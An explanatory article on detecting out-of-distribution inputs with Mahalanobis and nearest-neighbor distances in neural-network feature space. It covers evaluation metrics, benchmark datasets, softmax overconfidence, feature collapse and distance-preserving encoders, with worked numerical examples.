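# Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance detectors in deep feature space

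## What is a feature-distance detector, and how is one judged?

A feature-distance detector identifies inputs that are unlike the data a neural network was trained on. The network computes an internal vector of numbers for each input, and the detector flags a new input if its vector lies far from the regions occupied by the training data. Two distances are common. The Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest class mean, with each direction weighted by the inverse of the within-class variance. The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance is the distance to the k-th closest training vector.

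A detector is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these". In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) describe a model that recognizes certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may receive pictures of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion, and it will still label them as one of the lesion types it was trained on. A detector running alongside the model can withhold that answer and send the picture to a doctor.

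### Features, logits and softmax

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, written φ, contains nearly all of the network's layers and turns an image x into a vector φ(x). The coordinates of this vector are the features. In the ResNet-18 network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used for small images, there are 512 of them. They are also known as penultimate-layer or pre-logit features, because only one layer follows. That last layer is linear and computes one number per class, the logit:

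f_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

Here w_c is a learned vector of weights for class c and b_c a learned offset. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

For three classes with logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its softmax confidence.

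Distance detectors are usually post-hoc, meaning that they need only an already trained network and no retraining. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, sort post-hoc detectors by what they read: the logits or softmax outputs, the features, or both. Three scores computed from the outputs alone serve as the usual comparison for distances:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is the softmax confidence itself.
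- The maximum logit, from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), is the largest f_c(x) before the softmax.
- The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) when signed so that higher means more familiar, a smooth version of the largest logit.

### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from another source and usually show none of the training classes. For example, a classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes such as apples and bottles, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are both OOD for this classifier. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because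 its pictures also show single everyday objects in the same style, while SVHN is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, describes near-OOD images as differing from the ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD images as also differing in visual style or domain.

The boundary between ID and OOD is partly a choice. A blurry photograph of a dog comes from a different distribution than sharp ones, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as ID if "dog" is one of the classifier's classes. The paper also offers a second, harder test that adds such altered images to the ordinary ID images, and the detector should classify both as ID.

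Several neighboring fields study almost the same problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Novelty detection treats all the training data as a single class, and anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples in that data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021). Open-set recognition is close to OOD detection but typically takes its unknown classes from the same dataset as the known ones.

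### From a score to a decision

Every detector discussed here reduces an input to one number. Sun and colleagues negate the distance so that a higher number means a more familiar input. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality.

The detector also needs a threshold, which should be set using only ID data because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. With 10,000 held-out ID images, for example, we compute their scores and set the threshold so that the 9,500 highest pass. The detector then accepts any input that scores at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. It will reject about 5% of ID images however good the scoring method is, but a better method will accept fewer unfamiliar images.

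### FPR95 and AUROC on ten scores

FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input is scored as more familiar than a randomly drawn OOD input, so 100% means perfect ordering and 50% is chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies that ties count half.

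Suppose detectors A and B each score five ID images and five OOD images from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a more familiar image.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 4 | 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 92% | 40% |
| B | 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 | 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 92% | 20% |

AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. There are 25 pairs here. Under detector A, the ID images with scores 10, 9, 8 and 7 outscore every OOD image, which accounts for 20 pairs. The ID image with score 4 outscores the OOD images at 3, 2 and 1 but not those at 6 and 5, so the total is 23 of 25, or 92%. Under detector B, the ID images with scores 10, 9 and 8 outscore every OOD image, which accounts for 15 pairs. Those with scores 6 and 5 each outscore four OOD images, all but the one at 7, so the total is again 23.

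FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID images, which means all five in this example. Detector A's threshold therefore drops to 4, so it also accepts the OOD images at 6 and 5, and its FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%. Detector B's threshold is 5, so it accepts only the OOD image at 7, and its FPR95 is 20%. The two detectors order the images equally well overall, but A gives one ID image a low score, and FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images.

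The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive, and papers differ on this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) calls ID images positive, which leads to the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues call OOD images positive. A study that follows the second convention may set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and then report how many ID images are wrongly rejected. On the ten scores, this reverses the ranking of the two detectors. To catch all five OOD images, detector A must reject every score up to 6, including one ID image (20%), while B must reject every score up to 7, including two (40%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found published benchmarks whose FPR95 figures are different quantities for this reason. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point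 out, swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

Fixing the threshold on ID data also allows the same threshold to be used for every kind of unfamiliar input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this with two CIFAR-10 models. One used ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, which computes softmax confidence after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. The other was SNGP, a network trained to preserve distances between inputs. With each threshold set to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, but 50.9% of the SVHN house numbers. SNGP accepted 14.1% and 5.0%, respectively. Neither detector was better on both sets, so an FPR95 figure means little without the name of the OOD set. ODIN's AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%, even though it accepted about half the house numbers at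 this threshold.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% rejects 80 of them, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495. About six in seven rejections are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because it depends on the base rate. That dependence also makes it hard to compare across test sets with different proportions of OOD inputs, and most comparisons of distance detectors rely on AUROC and FPR95.

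### The test sets

Most published results come from a few collections of images. Zhang and colleagues arranged them into suites, each with one ID dataset and several OOD sets. These are the three that matter most for distance detectors:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
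| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, Textures contains patterned surfaces, and Places365 contains scenes. ImageNet-1K is far larger than the CIFAR sets, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. SSB-hard has 980 other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K is part of. The iNaturalist set contains images of plants.

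The meanings of "near" and "far" differ slightly between the CIFAR and ImageNet rows. Zhang and colleagues classified the CIFAR OOD sets by image content. This became ambiguous with ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes, so they classified those OOD sets by how difficult they were for the detectors in their study. Worse performance on ImageNet near-OOD images is therefore partly a result of the definition. Far-OOD sets are not always easier when the classification is based on content. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, they measured an AUROC of 80.3% for MSP on the near-OOD sets and 77.8% on the far-OOD sets.

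A more serious problem is that many supposed OOD images for ImageNet contain an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each common test set. They found ID objects in 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures, but in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. The share was 59.5% in Places, a subset of Places365 popular in earlier ImageNet studies. Some of these images belong to a class that overlaps with an ImageNet class, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Others have an object from an ImageNet class in the background.

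In-distribution (ID) images left in an out-of-distribution test set bias the comparison against better detectors. One such image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognizes the pole with high confidence, so the MSP detector accepts the image and the benchmark counts an error. If a weaker network misses the pole and gives low confidence, the benchmark counts a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photographs, FPR95 improved by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance. Older results on uncleaned sets may therefore understate how well distance detectors perform.

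Their remedy was NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves. Müller and Hein therefore report NINCO results separately, alongside the average over all five ImageNet test sets.

NINCO is no longer the hardest clean test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 of ImageNet's own validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes, despite their official labels. These images were collected in the same way as the ID data, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in photographic style, as it might with images from elsewhere. The paper tests 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent network, and the best FPR95 for each test set was 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. With 655 images, the standard error is at most about 2 percentage points, far too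 small to explain the gap. Detectors can therefore come close to solving far-OOD detection on ImageNet and still accept most of the nearest unfamiliar images as ID.

### A two-class example

The detectors are easiest to follow in a feature space small enough to draw. Suppose the encoder produces two coordinates instead of 512, and the training data has two equally common classes. The features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean (0, 0) for one class and (4, 0) for the other. Both distributions have the covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25), so within each class the coordinates vary independently, with variance 4 (standard deviation 2) along the first axis and variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5) along the second.

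When plotted, each class is a cloud four times as wide as it is high. About 95% of the class centered at (0, 0) lies between −4 and 4 on the first axis, and about 95% lies between −1 and 1 on the second. The other class has the same shape but is centered four units to the right, so the two clouds overlap in the middle.

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the class mean at (0, 0). The first is one standard deviation from the mean along the first axis. Nearly a third of the class lies at least that far to the left or right, so the point is ordinary. It is also halfway to the other class, which makes it hard to classify but no less familiar. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the mean along the second axis, and only about one training example in 16,000 lies at least that far up or down. It fits the other class no better, because that class's cloud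 is just as flat and centered at the same height. A distance suited to these features therefore has to treat (2, 0) as close and (0, 2) as remote.

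## Why can softmax confidence be high far from the training data, and when does distance do better?

Softmax confidence measures how much better one class fits an input than the others, not whether any class fits well, so an input far from all the training data can still receive a confident label. For a very common type of network, this is almost certain to happen once the input is far enough away.

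### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks. In these networks every layer is linear except for simple operations such as the ReLU function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem concerns an input x multiplied by a growing number α. For almost every x there is a class k such that p_k(αx) approaches 1 as α grows. The proof has four steps:

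1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the whole network is affine, so f(x) = Vx + a, with one row v_k and one offset a_k for each class. The number of patterns is finite, so the network divides the input space into finitely many such regions, and each region is convex.
2. The points αx form a ray from the origin. A ray cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, so after finitely many crossings it enters a final region and stays there.
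3. In that final region, the logit of class k exceeds the logit of class j by α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j). If v_k·x is larger than the corresponding value for every other class, this lead grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1.

"Almost every" leaves out inputs for which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network.

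Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 2 and 1 for an input in its final region, and the offsets are negligible. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. Multiplying the input by ten gives logits of 20 and 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, doesn't prevent high confidence on large enough inputs. With a temperature of 10, the input has to be ten times larger to reach the same confidence.

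Unlike softmax confidence, feature distance can identify these inputs as far from the training data. The logits are affine functions of the features, so one logit's lead over the others can grow without limit only if the feature vector does too. Because the training features occupy a bounded region, the distance to them must also grow without limit. A detector that measures distance on unnormalized features will therefore eventually reject the input, whatever its threshold.

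Another approach is to change the classifier itself. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra "none of these" class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of squared features. Squares grow faster than the features, so this logit overtakes the others far from the data. They also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalization, because their logits stay bounded.

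The theorem is less relevant to photographs than its title may suggest, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which puts most of the noise outside the valid pixel range. When they projected the scaled noise back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. A network can therefore be overconfident on valid images too, although the images in this test were artificial.

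The same network was less confident on real OOD images, which are not scaled-up training images. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, but 80% on SVHN house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100. The last two averages are too high for images that show none of the training classes, but they are not close to 100%, so the theorem cannot be the main explanation for errors on ordinary test sets.

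### Directions that softmax cannot register

Another reason for high confidence involves no infinite scaling. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, and each difference has the form

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = (w_i − w_j)·φ(x) + b_i − b_j

With C classes, all these differences follow from C − 1 of them, such as those between class 1 and each other class. Softmax confidence therefore depends on at most C − 1 directions of the feature space. Moving a feature vector perpendicular to all of them changes none of the probabilities. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten classes, which leaves at least 503 such perpendicular directions. The maximum logit and the energy score use the logits themselves instead of their differences, so they depend on at most one more direction.

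The number of feature-space directions that have no effect on softmax depends on the number of classes. A ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has 2,048 features, so it has at least 1,049 such directions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has only 512 features and may have none.

In the previous section's example of two Gaussian classes, the best possible classifier gives the class at (0, 0) a lead of 2 − z₁ over the class at (4, 0), where z₁ is the first coordinate. The second coordinate cancels out because both classes have the same mean and variance along it, so that direction is invisible to the classifier. The table compares this classifier's confidence with the distance from the nearest class mean, measured in standard deviations along the direction of the displacement.

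| Feature vector | Softmax confidence | Standard deviations from nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.88 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 4 |
| (0, 100) | 0.88 | 200 |
| (−20, 0) | 0.9999999997 | 10 |

At (0, 100), confidence is still 0.88, the same as at the class mean, although no training example is nearby. The point is extremely unlikely under both classes, but softmax confidence depends only on the ratio of their likelihoods. The point (−20, 0) shows the effect of the theorem. It lies far from both classes, on the side away from the decision boundary, and its confidence is almost 1. The lowest confidence in the table is at (2, 0), though that point is fairly typical of either class. A softmax detector would therefore reject it before any of the remote points, while distance ranks all five sensibly.

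The same thing can happen in a real network. The network in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) classifies electronic-nose readings almost perfectly. It detected new substances much better when the researchers replaced its softmax score with Mahalanobis distance in a five-unit layer, which gave an AUROC of 97.1%.

### Feature collapse

Distance flags (0, 100) only because the encoder in the example keeps the second coordinate, which ordinary training does not require. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. Each input has two coordinates, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, apart from occasional random flips. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate, so an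 encoder can drop the second without losing accuracy. It then maps (1, 1000), which is a thousand standard deviations from the training data, to the same features as (1, 0).

An encoder can map an unfamiliar input onto features that training inputs also produce, an effect Van Amersfoort and colleagues named feature collapse. A detector that uses only those features then cannot tell the inputs apart, whether it uses softmax, Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors. Collecting more training examples for the detector does not help, because the features no longer contain the information that distinguishes the inputs.

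The lost information may not matter. A value of 1,000 in the second coordinate should be flagged if that coordinate is a medical measurement, but can be ignored if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The labels alone do not determine which case applies, so any method that preserves more information needs another assumption about which differences are important.

Collapse in image networks can come from shortcuts. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that if a superficial cue is enough to separate the training classes, the network can discard much of the rest of the image. The architecture also contributes. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that the layers usually used to shrink an image inside a network lose some of its fine detail, however the network was trained.

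### Encoders that preserve distance

One proposed remedy is to train the encoder so that it roughly preserves distances between inputs. The formal requirement, known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, is that for any two inputs x and x′

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between inputs, usually the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse. If K_L is 0.5, an image at least 10 away from every training image has features at least 5 away from all the training features. The upper bound prevents small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features, which would harm accuracy on new ID images.

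Van Amersfoort and colleagues built this idea into a network called DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification. DUQ has no softmax. It stores a center e_c for each class and computes a similarity between the input and that center:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates of the center and σ sets the scale. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that value is small. To discourage collapse, the training loss includes a gradient penalty:

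λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the sum of the similarities changes with the pixels, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the gradient has length 1, so it discourages both very steep and completely flat responses. A one-sided version that penalizes only steepness did not work in a two-dimensional test, which is unsurprising because a constant function incurs no penalty under it.

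The main experiment used CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. DUQ reached an AUROC of 92.7% with the penalty and 86.1% without it. An ordinary softmax network scored 90.6%, and an ensemble of five scored 93.3%. Distance to a class center therefore did slightly better than the single softmax network, but only after the penalty changed the features. The penalty also lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each pass through the training data take nearly four times as long.

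The benefit was smaller on another pair of datasets. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, AUROC against MNIST digits was 94.8% without the penalty and 95.5% at the best weight, λ = 0.05. It fell to 93.2% at λ = 0.5, the weight used for CIFAR-10. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty constrains the gradient of a single number, so an image could still change in any direction perpendicular to that gradient without affecting the number.

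Spectral normalization requires less computation. It limits how much each layer can stretch distances by dividing the layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. It also limits how much distances can shrink, but only when combined with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These bounds widen with depth, and for ten blocks with c = 0.5 they are about 0.001 and 58.

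In practice, the guarantee often does not hold. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* notes that most researchers get better results by allowing c to exceed 1, which removes the lower bound. Its analysis offers a weaker explanation for why the method can still work: under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the images.

SNGP combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises away from the training data. This output layer still needs a suitable encoder. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows in a two-dimensional demonstration that a Gaussian process on unrestricted features remains certain far from the data, while a similar model becomes uncertain there if its encoder has residual connections and spectral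 normalization.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, removed the special output layer. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and residual connections. It then fits one Gaussian to each class's features and flags inputs with low density under the resulting mixture. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, DDU averaged an AUROC of 97.9% over 25 runs, compared with 94.0% for SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that feature quality matters more than a complicated output layer. They acknowledge that residual connections may account for part of the gain even without spectral normalization.

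In later tests, Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the distance-preserving constraint in DUQ, SNGP and DDU, and found no strong relation between that strength and success at OOD detection. If preserving distances made these methods work, strengthening the constraint should have helped, at least up to a point. They suggest that it didn't because Euclidean distance between pixels means little for images. For example, moving a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left can change many pixel values without changing the content.

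They also tested whether the scores could separate correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. DDU's density had an AUROC of 67.3%. An ordinary network's softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, reached 78.2%, and SNGP, whose score comes from its class predictions, reached 83.3%. Distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct, because a network can classify an unusual image correctly and a typical one wrongly.

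DUQ proved difficult to train on more classes. Postels et al. and Mukhoti et al. both report that it did not converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. That paper attributes the problem to the gradient penalty, whereas Postels et al. attribute it to class centers that become noisy when each class has few examples.

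*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with an encoder that satisfies both bounds by construction. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) instead relaxes the constraint, on the grounds that it makes the methods impractical. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a central obstacle. DUQ and DDU are still used as standard methods, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both.

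### The familiarity hypothesis

Feature collapse concerns information the encoder discards, but detection also depends on how the remaining features respond to a new kind of object. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors using the logits work mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, not because the network has detected anything new. A network trained on dogs and birds has features for fur and feathers. A picture of a teapot activates few of them, so all the logits are low, even though no feature represents the spout.

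Their first piece of evidence comes from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on images from all ten. Images of the known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of the other four classes had about six. The feature vectors of unfamiliar images were also shorter and lay near the center of the feature space, between the clusters of known classes.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight object classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and added matching ImageNet pictures. They blurred only the object in each known-class image. If the blur reduced a feature's activation, that feature responded at least partly to the object. They then measured how much each group of features lowered the largest logit,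 compared with its usual level, on 857 images from seven new classes.

In the image with the lowest maximum logit, about 6.2 of the total reduction of 7.5 came from features that normally respond to the predicted object and count in favor of its class. Across all 857 images, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score. This is fairly direct evidence for the hypothesis for the maximum logit, although it comes from one network and one choice of classes.

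The hypothesis also led to three predictions:

- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for separating them from new objects fell from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Training on additional classes should help, because it produces more specific features.** With ten CIFAR-100 classes as the known ones, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The ten new classes used for testing were not among the 80.
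- **The maximum logit should outperform Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its class.** On CIFAR-10 with six known classes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3%, against 59.7% for Mahalanobis distance.

The Mahalanobis result is the weakest support for the hypothesis. A poorly fitted Gaussian could produce the same gap. A distance detector could also use missing features without contradicting the hypothesis, because an image without the usual dog features lies far from the average dog image in feature space.

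If the hypothesis is right, some unfamiliar inputs will be hard to detect with any score. For example, an image may contain both a dog and an unknown object. The dog activates all the familiar features and the maximum logit is high, so the detector misses the unknown object. Distance can help only if the unknown object changes some feature that the encoder computes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies of this kind. New classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect, because they have most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

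### The defense of softmax confidence

Missing features also help explain why softmax confidence works as well as it does. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax confidence typically reaches an AUROC between 75% and 99% when used to recognize unfamiliar inputs, far above chance, even though many papers say it cannot recognize them.

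They identify two properties of trained networks that make this possible. The first is that deep networks filter out whatever does not help distinguish the training classes. OOD images therefore tend to produce short feature vectors, or unusual combinations of features. Shorter vectors produce smaller logits and therefore lower confidence. If the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the previous section shrink by half, the largest probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Real OOD images thus usually have the opposite effect to the artificial scaling in Hein and colleagues' theorem, which enlarges the features.

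The other property is the arrangement of the class weight vectors w_c. Training tends to spread them evenly, about 120 degrees apart for three classes. A feature vector in an unusual direction then tends to fall between several classes and receive low confidence. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the weight vectors in different arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spread and the freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST images.

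They argue that two-dimensional pictures of overconfident networks are misleading because a network has little to filter in two dimensions, and the most obvious way to make an outlier is to enlarge a training input. To test the filtering effect more broadly, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it over 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but had visible traces of the digits.

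In their most useful experiment, they estimated how much of the remaining error a distance-based detector could fix. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They compared softmax entropy with the density of a Gaussian mixture fitted to the same features. They attributed whatever the density detector still missed to overlap between ID and OOD features.

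| ID data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Attributed to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 17.5 points |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 7.4 points |

On average, using the features directly recovered 4.2 points and left 7.4 points of error. By this estimate, the features account for more of the error than softmax does. But this split assumes that the Gaussian mixture describes the features well. If it doesn't, some of the 7.4 points come from the detector, and a better distance could recover them. The 4.2 points also include both overconfidence far from the data and low confidence on ambiguous ID images, like the point (2, 0) in the two-class example.

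Mukhoti and colleagues reply that feature density beats softmax even in these experiments. They also object to the choice of data, since the standard sets contain few ambiguous images. When they added digits that could be read in more than one way to MNIST, softmax entropy no longer separated the ID images from Fashion-MNIST. Feature density still separated them with a spectrally normalized ResNet-18, but not with two older types of network that have no residual connections. They attribute this failure to feature collapse. Pearce and colleagues had limited their claim to data with little ambiguity, so the two results are compatible.

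Pearce and colleagues' result conflicts more sharply with that of Dietterich and Guyer, who found Mahalanobis distance far worse than the logits. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Pearce and colleagues used OOD images from unrelated datasets and carefully tuned a mixture whose components could have different shapes. Dietterich and Guyer used new classes from the same dataset as the known ones, and modeled every class with a Gaussian of the same shape.

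## How does the Mahalanobis detector work?

The Mahalanobis detector models the features of each class as a Gaussian, gives every class the same covariance matrix, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class mean. Lee et al. (2018) introduced this method for trained softmax classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted one score that would flag both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

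### Fitting and scoring

Fitting takes one pass of the N labeled training images through the network. Scoring a new image then takes a few matrix operations.

1. For each class c, average the feature vectors of its training images. This gives the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training feature vector the mean of its own class y_i, and compute one covariance matrix from all these deviations: S = (1/N) Σ_i (φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ.
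3. For a new image x, compute the squared distance to every class mean: d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score: MD(x) = min_c d_c(x).
5. Reject the image if MD(x) exceeds a threshold that 95% of held-out ID images stay below.

The covariance is called "tied" because all classes share it, which reduces the number of values to estimate. For 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Separate matrices for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would have 1.3 million in total, and each matrix would have to be estimated from only 5,000 images.

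In the two-class example, the means are (0, 0) and (4, 0) and S is diag(4, 0.25), so the squared distance from the first mean is z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25. The point (2, 0) is at squared distance 2²/4 = 1 from both means, so its MD is 1. The point (0, 2) is at squared distance 2²/0.25 = 16 from the first mean and 4²/4 + 16 = 20 from the second, so its MD is 16. With two Gaussian coordinates, 95% of each class lies within a squared distance of about 6 from its mean. A threshold near 6 therefore accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 2), although both points are at Euclidean distance 2 from the first mean.

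### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues motivated the Gaussian model with a classical result: if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. To see this, write z for the feature vector and π_c for the share of inputs that belong to class c. Up to a constant that is the same for all classes,

log(π_c p(z | c)) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + log π_c

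= −½ zᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c by dividing π_c p(z | c) by its sum over all classes. The term −½ zᵀS⁻¹z doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels and leaves

p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j)

with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. This is a softmax classifier. In the two-class example, the weight vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the offsets differ by 2. The first class therefore leads by 2 − z₁, as in the previous section. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the logits would no longer be linear in the features.

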